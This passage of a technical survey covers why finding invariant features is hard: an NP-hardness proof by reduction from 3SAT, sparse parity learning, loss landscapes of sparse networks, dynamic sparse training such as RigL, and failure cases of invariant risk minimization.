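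These rates are for prediction. The L1 penalty needs much stricter conditions to select the right features, which is what matters under distribution shift.

### Two features in two environments

Invariance adds a requirement that the L1 penalty does not address. Call a set of features invariant if the best linear predictor on that set has the same coefficients in every environment. Let X₁ have variance 1, and let

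Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = cY + noise,

where both noises are independent with variance 1 and c depends on the environment. X₁ is a cause of the label and X₂ an effect of it. The best coefficients are as follows.

| Features used | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.4 |

If the two environments have c = 1 and c = 2, {X₁} is the only non-empty invariant set. The empty set is always invariant, so the problem is to decide whether there is an invariant set with nonzero coefficients. Here, that required testing all three non-empty sets.

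With c = 1 and c = 0.5, {X₂} also passes, because its coefficient, 2c/(2c² + 1), is the same for any two values of c whose product is ½. More data from these two environments would not rule out {X₂}, but a third environment with c = 2 would. Gu and colleagues give a similar example, in which {X₁} and {X₂} are both invariant but their union is not.

The residual variance (the variance of the prediction errors) does distinguish the two sets. For {X₂} it is 0.67 when c = 1 and 1.33 when c = 0.5, while for {X₁} it is 1 in both cases. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) defines a predictor as invariant if its risk is equal in all environments. Like REx, however, this stricter test would reject the invariant predictor in the earlier regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues.

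Each check takes only a small linear calculation, but the number of sets doubles with every added feature.

| Features | Non-empty subsets | Subsets of 1 to 5 features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 637 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 21,699 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 million |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 79 million |

A computer that checks a billion subsets per second would take 13 days to check every subset of 50 features, and about 40 trillion years for 100 features. Checking only subsets of up to five features makes both searches easy, but it works only if the set being sought has no more than five features.

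### The reduction from 3SAT

Gu and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard with only two environments. The problem is to decide whether some non-empty set of features has the same nonzero coefficients in both environments, given the exact covariances among the features and between the features and the label in each environment. A learner would have these exact covariances after seeing unlimited data, so the hardness doesn't come from sampling error.

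The proof turns a 3SAT formula with q clauses into a regression problem. Each clause contains three literals (variables or their negations) and is true for seven of the eight combinations of true and false. The proof creates one feature for each of these seven combinations in each clause, plus one extra feature, for a total of d = 7q + 1 (701 features for 100 clauses). Two features other than the extra one conflict if they belong to the same clause or give some variable opposite values. For example, the feature for "v₁ true, v₂ false, v₃ false" in one clause conflicts with every feature of another clause that makes v₁ false.

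In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1 and covariance 1 with the label. The best coefficients for any set of features are therefore all 1, so a set is invariant exactly when coefficients of 1 are also best in the second environment. By the least-squares equations, this means that for every feature in the set, its covariances in the second environment with all features in the set, including its own variance, add up to its covariance with the label.

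The second environment has these values (leaving aside clauses that contain both a variable and its negation, which need a small correction):

- Every feature has variance 5d.
- Two ordinary features have covariance 1 if they conflict and 0 if they don't.
- The extra feature has covariance ½ with every ordinary feature.
- The covariance with the label is 5d + ½ for ordinary features and 5d + q/2 for the extra one.

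An invariant set then has to encode a solution of the formula.

1. For an ordinary feature in the set, the sum is 5d, plus the number of its conflicts within the set, plus ½ if the extra feature is present. It must equal 5d + ½. The extra feature is therefore in the set, and there are no conflicts.
2. For the extra feature, the sum is 5d plus half the number of ordinary features in the set. It must equal 5d + q/2, so the set has exactly q ordinary features.
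3. Since features of the same clause conflict, the q features come from q different clauses. Each makes its clause true, and together they never give a variable two values. They spell out an assignment that satisfies the formula.

Conversely, every satisfying assignment gives one invariant set. A fast test for invariant sets would therefore be a fast test for 3SAT.

The reduction also shows that finding the invariant predictor can be hard even when the data determine it completely. The reduction preserves the number of solutions, so a 3SAT formula with at most one satisfying assignment produces a regression problem with at most one non-trivial invariant set. This problem meets the identification condition of Fan and colleagues. 3SAT remains hard when the formula is guaranteed to have at most one satisfying assignment, in the slightly weaker sense that a polynomial-time algorithm would solve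 every NP problem with high probability instead of certainty.

The problem stays hard under several natural extra assumptions. Gu and colleagues prove that it is still NP-hard if the residual variance must match as well, so the test that exposed X₂ gives no general shortcut. It is also NP-hard if each feature is correlated with only a bounded number of others, or if the features are uncorrelated in one environment, as they already are in the reduction. Testing small sets first does not help either, because every invariant set in the reduction has q + 1 features, and checking smaller sets does not reveal whether an invariant set exists.

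The theorem is about linear models, but it also applies to mask search, because a linear model is a single-layer neural network and masking its weights amounts to choosing features. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time mask search can find an invariant subnetwork in every case where one exists, even if it is allowed to refit the remaining weights.

### Approximate answers

In ordinary sparse regression, we can avoid the hard problem by using the L1 penalty and accepting good predictions instead. This doesn't work for invariance, at least in the worst case. In the reduction, the coefficients of an invariant predictor are all 0 or 1, so a learner that estimates each one to within less than ½ can recover the exact set by rounding. Gu and colleagues show that rounding works whenever the squared difference between the learner's predictions and those of some invariant predictor is below 1/(20d) of the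 label's total variance over the two environments. Finding predictions that close is therefore as hard as 3SAT.

With 701 features, 1/(20d) is about 0.00007, so this result by itself rules out only very accurate approximations. A refined construction raises the threshold to the order of d^(−ε) for any fixed ε > 0. The paper therefore concludes that pursuing invariance is fundamentally harder than pursuing sparsity, for which a fast algorithm's error keeps shrinking as data accumulate.

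However, the refined result has little bearing on problems of realistic size. It relies on hiding a hard block of about d^(ε/3) features among many auxiliary ones. With ε = 0.3 and a million features, the block has about four features, which a computer could search almost instantly. The block becomes hard to search only when d is astronomically large. It remains open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always get within some error that stays fixed as d grows.

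### A penalty with a computation budget

Since no fast method can work in every case, Gu and colleagues propose one that works under an added assumption. For K environments, it minimizes

(1/K) Σₑ Rₑ(β) + γ Σⱼ wₖ(j) · |βⱼ|,

where β is the vector of coefficients, γ sets the strength of the penalty and k is a computation budget. This is an L1 penalty with a separate weight for each feature. To get the weight of feature j, the algorithm looks at every set of at most k features that contains j and measures how much the best linear prediction from that set varies between environments. The smallest variation is the weight. A feature that belongs to a small invariant set has weight zero and goes unpenalized.

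Once the weights are known, the problem is convex. Computing the weights takes most of the work because the number of feature sets grows roughly as dᵏ, where d is the number of features and k is the maximum set size. With 100 features, there are 5,050 sets of one or two features and 79 million sets of one to five.

In the two-variable example with c = 1 and c = 2, a budget of one is enough. The weight is 0 for X₁ and about 0.24 for X₂. Once γ exceeds about 12.7, the minimizer drops X₂ and gives X₁ a coefficient of exactly 1. With c = 1 and c = 0.5, both weights are 0, so the penalty vanishes and the method returns the ordinary pooled regression at any γ, with coefficients of 0.67 on X₁ and 0.44 on X₂.

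The added assumption is that every truly invariant feature belongs to some invariant set of at most k features. If the invariant features are uncorrelated with each other in every environment, k = 1 is enough. If they form uncorrelated blocks, k has to be the size of the largest block. An example where k = 1 fails is Y = X₁ + X₃ + noise, where both features have variance 1 and the correlation ρ between them differs between environments. The best coefficient on X₁ alone is 1 + ρ, and the same holds for X₃, so each feature looks spurious by itself and only the pair is invariant. In the 3SAT construction, this dependence extends over all q + 1 features, so k would have to be q + 1.

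Gu and colleagues tested the method on daily returns of 100 large American stocks. They predicted two real estate stocks from the other stocks and the previous day's returns, with a budget of two. They used two 100-day periods as training environments, tuned γ on the next 200 days, and tested on four later 100-day periods. The share of variance explained in the worst test period averaged 0.13 for one stock and 0.05 for the other. Anchor regression, an older method for shifted data, scored −0.20 and −0.02, which is worse than always predicting zero. The gains are small, and the tuning needed a third environment. We also can't tell from this experiment whether the assumption held, because nobody knows the true invariant set for stock returns.

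### Sparse parities and juntas

Features can be hard to find even in a single environment if they matter only in combination. The k-sparse hypotheses of Aaronson and colleagues are also called k-juntas, and some of them are easy to learn. For example, if the label is 1 exactly when three particular random bits are all 1, then each of those bits is correlated with the label, which is 1 in a quarter of the cases where the bit is 1 and never where it is 0. A learner can therefore find the three bits one at a time.

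The hard case is the sparse parity, which generalizes the XOR rule. Each input is a random string of n values, +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses it as a test problem because it takes very little data to learn but a lot of computation. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of three features. A wrong set matches each label with probability ½, so after 30 examples the chance that any wrong set still fits is about 1 in 55,000. But a guess with only two of the three right features predicts no better than a coin toss, so the learner can't tell that it is close.

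This absence of partial credit leads to a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages that carry some error. Such an algorithm needs on the order of nᵏ queries to learn a k-sparse parity. A similar bound applies to gradient descent with a constant level of noise, whatever the network's architecture. Other algorithms can do better if all labels are correct, because the labeled examples then give a system of linear equations modulo 2, which Gaussian elimination solves in polynomial time. Gaussian elimination fails if even a small fraction of the labels are wrong. Researchers conjecture that every algorithm then needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, and the security of several encryption schemes relies on this conjecture.

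Barak and colleagues trained a wide range of networks on parities with n = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) solved every combination, reaching 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials for some learning rate. The networks had no mask and no built-in preference for sparse functions, yet the number of steps grew roughly as nᵏ, close to the lower bound, though the scaling got worse for larger n.

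Accuracy typically stayed near chance for most of training and then rose abruptly. According to Barak and colleagues, the average gradient differs slightly between the relevant inputs and the others, and training steadily amplifies this difference without a visible change in the loss. Two results count against the idea that training searches at random until it succeeds. In a million trials, no run finished much earlier than usual, whereas a random search would sometimes succeed early. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and very little on the order of the examples. For an idealized architecture, Barak and colleagues prove that the error stays at 49% or more for almost the whole time before convergence.

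Dense training can thus find sparse features unaided, as long as k is small. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) studies parities over a random subset of any size, which typically contains about half of the inputs. It proves that gradient methods with random initialization and noisy or memory-limited updates cannot do even slightly better than chance on these parities in a polynomial number of steps.

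These results also depend on the inputs being uniformly random. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) proved that under certain other input distributions, gradient descent on a two-layer network learns sparse parities that linear methods cannot learn efficiently. To see why the distribution matters, suppose each input is +1 with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the label is the product of three inputs. Each relevant input then has a covariance of 0.19 with the label, and each irrelevant one has a covariance of zero, so each relevant input can be detected on its own, as in the easy junta.

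### What the refuted exponential time hypothesis changes

In October 2026 an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP turned out to be false. The exponential time hypothesis held that, for some constant a > 0, every algorithm for 3SAT needs time 2^(aN) on formulas with N variables. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, whose core an internal Claude model had found ten days earlier. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a long-running theory blog, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial times

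2^O(N log log N / √log N).

By late November a simpler refutation had appeared, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported.

This running time is below 2^(aN) for every positive constant a once N is large enough, but it still grows faster than any polynomial. It therefore does not contradict the theorem of Gu and colleagues, which assumes only P ≠ NP.

The reduction turns q clauses into 7q + 1 features, so the problem grows only in proportion to the formula. With a standard lemma that limits the number of clauses, the exponential time hypothesis would have given a sharper result: finding out whether an invariant set exists takes time at least 2^(bd) for some constant b > 0. No algorithm could then have improved on exhaustive search by more than a constant factor in the exponent. This bound may still be true, but because the hypothesis has failed, the argument from 3SAT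 no longer supports it.

The new algorithm also doesn't directly speed up the search for invariant sets. To use it, we would have to translate the regression problem into a 3SAT formula, and the arithmetic on two d × d matrices would require far more than d variables. Computational Complexity explains that translating the traveling salesman problem likewise adds so many variables that the algorithm gives no speedup.

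Only some of the lower bounds for choosing k items out of n relied on the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis implied that finding k mutually connected points in a network of n points takes time that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, and that argument no longer holds. The statistical query bound for parities is a theorem that doesn't depend on the hypothesis. The conjecture that parities are hard to learn when some labels are wrong is a separate assumption, which neither P ≠ NP nor the exponential time hypothesis is known to imply.

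The algorithm behind OpenAI's main theorem has no practical effect on solving 3SAT. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The refutation raises the question of how far to trust P ≠ NP, especially since two other standard hardness assumptions, on 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths, were refuted in the same month. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives a reason to treat P ≠ NP differently, because a polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT would provide one for every problem in NP, while no comparable theorem supported the other two assumptions. This is an argument from plausibility, and P versus NP remains open.

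### Worst cases and natural data

NP-hardness rules out a guarantee of finding the invariant features efficiently on every dataset, unless P = NP, but an algorithm may still succeed on many datasets. Practical solvers handle many large 3SAT formulas even though 3SAT is NP-hard, and Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the new algorithm will never beat them. The regression problems in the reduction are as artificial as the hardest formulas, because their covariances are chosen so that the coefficients agree across environments only for feature sets that encode a solution to a 3SAT formula. No theorem establishes how often data from hospitals or cameras have this structure. Gu and colleagues note that the invariant set is identifiable with probability 1 when the environments come from sufficiently general interventions on a causal system, but this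 result does not bound the time needed to find the set.

The difficulty also depends on the number of candidate features. With 20, a laptop can test all of the about one million subsets. A pretrained network may have 2,048 outputs in its next-to-last layer, which is too many to test every subset, so the learner needs either a small limit on how many features it can select or some structure to exploit.

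Natural features also rarely behave like parities. An animal's outline and the color of the background each predict the label on their own, so a learner can improve its predictions by finding either one. This makes predictive features easy to find, whether they are invariant or spurious. But the improvement in prediction doesn't help the learner tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem of Gu and colleagues shows to be hard.

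An exactly invariant predictor may also be unnecessary. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a classifier tells cows from camels, and the background matches the animal in 95% of the pictures in one environment and 70% in the other. An invariant predictor ignores the background, but a predictor that gives it some weight could do better if the background matches in more than half of the test pictures. Their penalty allows this because a moderate γ shrinks the coefficients of unstable features without removing them. However, if the background matches in fewer than half of the test pictures, the remaining weight favors the wrong animal more often than the right one.

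## Studies of the training landscape: why gradient descent misses sparse solutions

NP-hardness concerns every possible algorithm on the worst possible data. But almost everyone trains neural networks with gradient descent or one of its variants, which repeatedly change the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. These methods use only information about the loss near the current weights, so they can miss a good sparse network even when another algorithm would find it quickly.

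### Two small non-convex problems

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the output should equal the input, the loss for an input of 1 is

(1 − w₁w₂)².

The loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0). If the loss were convex, it would be zero at the midpoint too.

The loss falls steadily along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and is (1 − t²)² a fraction t of the way along. But the gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. If it starts near (0, 0), it moves slowly at first, because the loss only falls from 1 to 0.98 over the first tenth of the line. Gradient descent can therefore make little progress even when there is a downhill path to a perfect solution.

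Masks add a different kind of non-convexity. The mask (1, 0) keeps the first of two weights and (0, 1) keeps the second, but their average, (½, ½), is not a mask. No small step leads from one mask to another, so there is no gradient to follow. Some methods let the entries take values between 0 and 1 during training and round them at the end. Others choose the mask by a rule, such as magnitude pruning, and use gradient descent only for the remaining weights.

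### Three networks with the same mask

Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, investigated why networks that are sparse from the start end up worse than networks that become sparse through pruning. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs, at sparsity levels of 80, 91, 96 and 98%. At each level they compared three networks with the same mask:

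- For the pruned network, they started with all the weights and gradually removed the smallest ones during training. This produced the mask.
- For the lottery network, they applied the mask from the start and gave the remaining weights the same initial values as in the dense network.
- For the scratch network, they applied the mask from the start and drew new random initial values.

The lottery and scratch networks have the same adjustable weights as the pruned network, so they could in principle compute whatever it computes. The pruned network lost almost no accuracy at 80% sparsity and still classified 69% of the test images correctly at 98% sparsity. The other two networks had about the same accuracy as each other and did much worse than the pruned network. Since the pruned network shows that good weights exist for this mask, training must have failed to find them in the other two.

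The experimenters first checked whether the training loss rises between the starting points and the pruned solution. Using 500,000 training images, they measured the loss at closely spaced points along straight lines to that solution. One line started from the dense network's initial weights, another from the same weights with the mask applied, and a third from new random weights with the mask applied. The loss fell all the way along each line. On the line from the dense start, it stayed nearly flat for a long stretch and then dropped sharply, much as it does between (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the small example. However, drawing such a line requires already having the pruned solution, and the gradient at the start does not necessarily point along it.

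They then looked at the region between the finished scratch network and the pruned one. Along the straight line between them, the loss rose as high as in a randomly initialized network. A curve might avoid this barrier, so they searched for curves of the form

B(t) = (1 − t)²θ₀ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁ + t²θ₂,

where θ₀ and θ₂ are the weights of the two networks and θ₁ is a third set of weights, which they adjusted to minimize the average loss along the curve. When θ₁ had to obey the mask, the barrier became much lower but did not disappear. A cubic curve, which has two adjustable points, did no better. When θ₁ could use all the weights, they consistently found curves with a much lower loss, which fell almost without interruption from the scratch network to the pruned one.

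In the small example, extra weights can remove the barrier. With one hidden unit, any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) has to cross w₁ = 0, where the loss is 1. Suppose a mask had removed a second hidden unit and we now restore it, so that the loss is (1 − w₁w₂ − w₃w₄)². Then w₃w₄ can rise from 0 to 1 while w₁ and w₂ shrink to zero, and fall back to 0 while w₁ and w₂ go from zero to −1. If w₁w₂ and w₃w₄ add up to 1 throughout, the loss is zero along the whole path.

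The ResNet-50 results do not prove that the mask cuts off every downhill path. Evci and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated curve might still exist, although quadratic curves were enough to connect solutions in earlier work on dense networks. They also could not tell whether the scratch network had stopped at a local minimum or at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads down. They studied one architecture and one dataset, with fixed masks from magnitude pruning. The pruned solution is good only in terms of in-distribution accuracy. The experiment compares how well different kinds of training reach a low loss under a mask, and does not examine which features the networks use.

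### Spurious valleys in wide sparse networks

Sparsity can provably create traps of this kind, which *On the Landscape of One-hidden-layer Sparse Networks and Beyond* (Lin, Sun and Zhang, 2022) calls spurious valleys. The weight settings with a loss of at most some value α may form separate pieces, with no continuous path from one to another. A piece is a spurious valley if the loss inside it cannot get close to the lowest possible loss. Training that starts in a spurious valley has to raise the loss above α before it can reach a better solution.

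Lin and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer has no spurious valleys if its final layer is dense and it has at least as many hidden units as training examples, even if its first layer is sparse. The proof covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, under mild conditions on the data. They also show that if both layers are sparse, then for every width of three or more, some network has a spurious valley on some dataset.

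Their numerical example has three inputs, two hidden units and three outputs. The first hidden unit connects inputs 1 and 2 to outputs 1 and 2, and the second connects inputs 2 and 3 to outputs 2 and 3. With a linear activation, the network should learn these effects:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the valley, the first hidden unit produces both effects on output 1, the effect of input 1 on output 2, and 2 of the 8 that output 2 should get from input 2. The second unit supplies the other 6. Only the effect of input 3 on output 3 is missing, which gives a loss of ½ · 2² = 2. Only the second unit could supply this effect. But if that unit became connected to input 3 and output 3, input 3 would also affect output 2 and input 2 would also affect output 3. Both of those effects should be zero,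 and the errors they add outweigh the gain, so no small change lowers the loss.

A better solution, with a loss of about 0.28, uses the first unit for the entire 8 and leaves the second free for output 3. Reaching this solution requires first removing the second unit's contribution of 6, which raises the loss. Adding hidden units doesn't help if the mask connects them only to other outputs.

Lin and colleagues therefore recommend pruning the final layer only lightly. Evci and colleagues had already limited its sparsity to 80% in their ResNet-50 experiments. The number of outputs also matters, because the trap in the example arises when two outputs compete for one hidden unit. Lin and colleagues prove that linear networks with a single output have no spurious valleys, even if every layer is sparse.

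These theorems leave many cases unresolved. The positive one requires as many hidden units as training examples, but ResNet-50 has 2,048 units before its final layer and ImageNet has over a million images. The negative one shows that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. Training can be slow even when the landscape has no valleys. In experiments with five-layer networks with 400 units per layer, trained on 400 examples, sparse networks with a dense final layer reached near-zero training loss but usually took much longer than dense ones.

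### Hard problems with the mask already given

In linear regression, all the difficulty lies in choosing the mask, because least squares then gives the best coefficients immediately. This changes with a second layer. Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021), in *Spurious Valleys, NP-hardness, and Tractability of Sparse Matrix Factorization With Fixed Support*, consider the problem of approximating a matrix A by a product XYᵀ, where fixed masks determine which entries of X and Y may be nonzero. This amounts to training a two-layer linear network under a given mask. Without masks, a standard matrix decomposition solves the problem in polynomial time. With arbitrary masks, they prove that it is NP-hard to get within

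2⁻¹² · (mn)⁻⁷

of the lowest possible loss for an m × n matrix.

In a search for an invariant subnetwork, choosing the mask and then choosing the weights can therefore both be hard. However, the result about weights concerns extreme precision. For a 10 × 10 matrix, the tolerance is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, far smaller than training a network requires. Le and colleagues leave open whether the problem becomes easy with a looser tolerance, and they give a fast algorithm for finding the weights for several families of structured masks.

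Gradient descent can fail even on easy instances. Let X and Y be 2 × 2 matrices whose upper-right entries must be zero, and let A have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). Matching A exactly requires the product p = x₂₂y₂₂ to equal −1. If we fix p and choose the other entries to minimize the loss, the minimum is as follows.

| p | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.35 |
| growing without limit | approaches 1 |

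Starting from p = 5, reaching the solution at p = −1 requires crossing a barrier of height 2. Small steps that always lower the loss move p in the other direction, so p grows forever and the loss never falls below 1. The difficulty comes only from the loss landscape, since the problem is an LU decomposition, which a textbook algorithm computes in a few operations.

For some masks, no best solution exists. With the same masks and the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), the loss can get as close to zero as we like, but only if some weights grow without limit. Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2023) show in *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?* that the same thing can happen in ReLU networks, so training may diverge. Penalizing large weights guarantees that a best solution exists, but the loss may then stay high. They also prove that best weights always exist for networks with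 one hidden layer and a single output.

### Weak gradients and relearned solutions

*Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the ResNet-50 experiment, examined a simpler explanation for why sparse training fails. It found that sparse networks have very low gradient flow at the start of training. Gradient flow is the squared length of the gradient, which indicates how much a small step will lower the loss.

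Part of the cause is that initial weights are usually drawn with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. If a mask removes 95% of the connections, the variance of the signal falls to about 5% of its intended value after one layer and to 0.25% after two. Counting only each unit's remaining connections in n corrects this. In a small MNIST network trained from scratch at 98% sparsity, the correction raised test accuracy from 11%, about chance level, to 90%. In ResNet-50 at 80% sparsity it made no difference, probably because the architecture has other ways to keep signals in range. Poor initialization therefore doesn't explain the gap in the original experiment.

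Lottery tickets also have poor gradient flow, even though they train well after rewinding. Evci and colleagues conclude that they succeed because they mostly relearn the pruned solution from which their masks came. After training, the ResNet-50 tickets were more than five times closer to that solution than the scratch networks were, and no barrier separated them from it. They disagreed with the pruned network on 9% of the test images, compared with 20% for the scratch networks.

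If the dense network relied on a spurious feature such as color, and pruning did not change that, a ticket that relearns nearly the same function should also rely on that feature. The study measured only in-distribution accuracy, so it did not test this.

### Dynamic sparse training

If a fixed mask traps gradient descent, one option is to change the mask during training. Dynamic sparse training does this while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant, so it never needs the memory for a dense network. The best-known method is RigL, introduced in *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019).

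1. Choose how sparse each layer should be, and start with a random mask and random weights.
2. Train the remaining weights for a fixed number of steps without changing the mask.
3. Remove the active weights with the smallest absolute values.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss for the missing connections, and activate those with the largest gradients, as many as were just removed.
5. Set the new weights to zero and return to step 2.

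The new weights start at zero, so adding them does not change what the network computes. Because their gradients are large, the loss will fall quickly once the weights begin to change. SET, an older method, adds new connections at random. The follow-up study compared both methods with other ways of training ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The sparse networks had 80% of their weights removed.

| Method | Test accuracy |
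|---|---|
| Sparse from scratch, fixed mask | 70.6% |
| Small dense network with about as many weights | 72.0% |
| SET | 72.9% |
| RigL | 74.4% |
| Lottery ticket, rewound to early training | 75.8% |
| Full dense network | 76.8% |

RigL closed about 60% of the gap between training from scratch and dense training, and needs about five times as many training steps to close all of it. Evci and colleagues attribute its advantage to better gradient flow, which rose after each change of the mask. As evidence, they reversed step 4 to add the connections with the smallest gradients, and accuracy fell to 73.8%. That is still higher than the 72.9% for random connections, so gradient size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

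Later methods have not clearly outperformed RigL. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) compared several methods with RigL on ViT-B/16, an image transformer, at 60 to 95% sparsity. Two newer methods, CHT and CHTs, did not differ significantly from RigL at any sparsity level, but the p-values were all between 0.05 and 0.08, so this is weak evidence that the methods are equally good. The question is more open for language models, and *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) still describes dynamic sparse training as underexplored there. Speed is another obstacle, because graphics processors are built for dense matrices. *BARTER* (2026) addresses this with a form of dynamic sparse training that runs on standard dense routines.

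Even if dynamic sparse training matched dense training, it would not select invariant features. RigL adds the connections expected to reduce training loss fastest. In the two-class version of Colored MNIST, where color predicts the training labels better than shape does, many of those connections would carry information about color. RigL also evaluates each missing connection separately. If a useful feature needs a new hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing connections are both missing, each connection has zero gradient while the other is absent.

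### A penalty with its own local minima

We can add an invariance penalty to the loss to make the search favor invariant features, but this makes the landscape harder to optimize. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calls the original two-level form of IRM "highly non-convex and difficult to solve." *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) notes that IRMv1 can also be non-convex, even with squared error, and that common optimizers sometimes stop at a local minimum.

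A model with a single weight is enough to show this. Let x have variance 1, let y be x plus noise in every environment, and let the model predict wx. With half the squared error as the loss, the risk is ½(w − 1)² plus a constant, which is convex and lowest at w = 1. The IRMv1 penalty is

w²(w − 1)².

The penalty is zero at w = 1 and at w = 0, where the model ignores its input, and it is positive in between. With a penalty weight of λ = 100, gradient descent from w = 0 stops at about w = 0.005. Gradient descent reaches w = 1 from any start between about 0.495 and 1.

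This may help explain why the original IRM experiment on Colored MNIST worked only when the penalty weight λ jumped a few hundred steps into training. By then, ordinary training had moved the network's weights away from zero. If λ is large from the start, the penalty can hold the network near a useless solution, even when the only available feature is invariant.

### When the global optimum uses the wrong feature

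A perfect optimizer would not solve the problem, because a predictor that uses spurious features can achieve the best value of the IRM objective. Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this with a simplified Colored MNIST, in which label, shape and color are each +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. Color disagrees with it 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other, so here shape is the better predictor even in training.

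Let a be the prediction when shape and color are both +1, and b the prediction when shape is +1 and color is −1. By symmetry, reversing both inputs reverses the prediction. If color disagrees with the label with probability β, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in β, so if the equation holds in two environments, it holds for every β, and further environments of this kind cannot rule out any more solutions. The terms that contain β match only if a = b or a + b = 1.25. The first case gives the predictor that uses only shape, with a = b = 0.8, and the one that always predicts zero. The second case includes the predictor with a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, which depends on color. This predictor has the lowest training loss of those with zero penalty, so IRMv1 selects it in the limit of large λ.

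| Predictor | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss at test (β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 with large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Shape only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The flaw comes from IRMv1's simplification of invariance. Rescaling this predictor's output would not help in either environment, but other changes to the final classifier would, so the original definition of invariance excludes it. IRMv1 does select shape in the original Colored MNIST, where the noise levels differ from those in the failing example. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with the failing example's noise levels, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM, although the calculation predicts that it would do worse. The calculation describes the exact optimum, which training with limited data may not reach.

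Limited data cause another problem, because the flip rates in a sample always differ slightly from the true ones. In an example with three environments, changing the flip rates by at most half a percentage point left the zero predictor as the only one that satisfied the IRMv1 condition exactly. A very large λ can therefore eliminate the right predictor along with the wrong ones.

### Too few environments

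Rosenfeld and colleagues' result does not depend on the IRMv1 simplification. In their model, each feature is the label (+1 or −1) multiplied by a strength, plus Gaussian noise. The strengths of the invariant features are fixed, while those of the spurious features change between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when the input is a linear function of the features, then except in degenerate cases, the global optimum of IRM is the right invariant predictor if and only if there are more environments than spurious features.

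Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail because spurious features can combine into one that looks invariant. Suppose there are two spurious features, both with noise of variance 1. Their strengths are 2 and 1 in the first training environment and 1 and 2 in the second. Their sum has strength 3 in both environments, so the same classifier is optimal for it in both. IRM includes this sum because adding it to the invariant features lowers the training risk. In a new environment with strengths of −2 and −1, the sum would point to the wrong label. A third training environment with strengths of 1 and 1 would have shown that the sum is not invariant, but with 100 spurious features, this would take at least 101 environments.

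This is compatible with the theorem on sparse IRM by Zhou and colleagues, where two environments are enough for any number of spurious features, because the learner there can only keep or drop whole features. The penalty compares the fitted predictor with the best one in each environment. If the learner kept both spurious features in the example, their best coefficients would be 4 and 2 in the first environment and 2 and 4 in the second, and the penalty would detect this difference. A neural network, however, can add the two features together in an early layer, and a mask on later layers can then act only on their sum.

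For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features on nearly all training inputs and uses them everywhere else. The share of training inputs on which it differs from the right predictor shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious features, and the IRM penalty shrinks along with it, so no realistic amount of data would reveal the difference. In a new environment far from the training ones, the predictor behaves like one trained with ERM, and if the spurious correlations are reversed strongly enough, it gets over 97% of the labels wrong.

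The theorem does not show that gradient descent would find this predictor, which is an unusual function designed to recognize the regions the training data occupy. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap. If the same inputs occurred in several environments, it would be harder for a network to treat the training data as a special case.

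### The trouble with width

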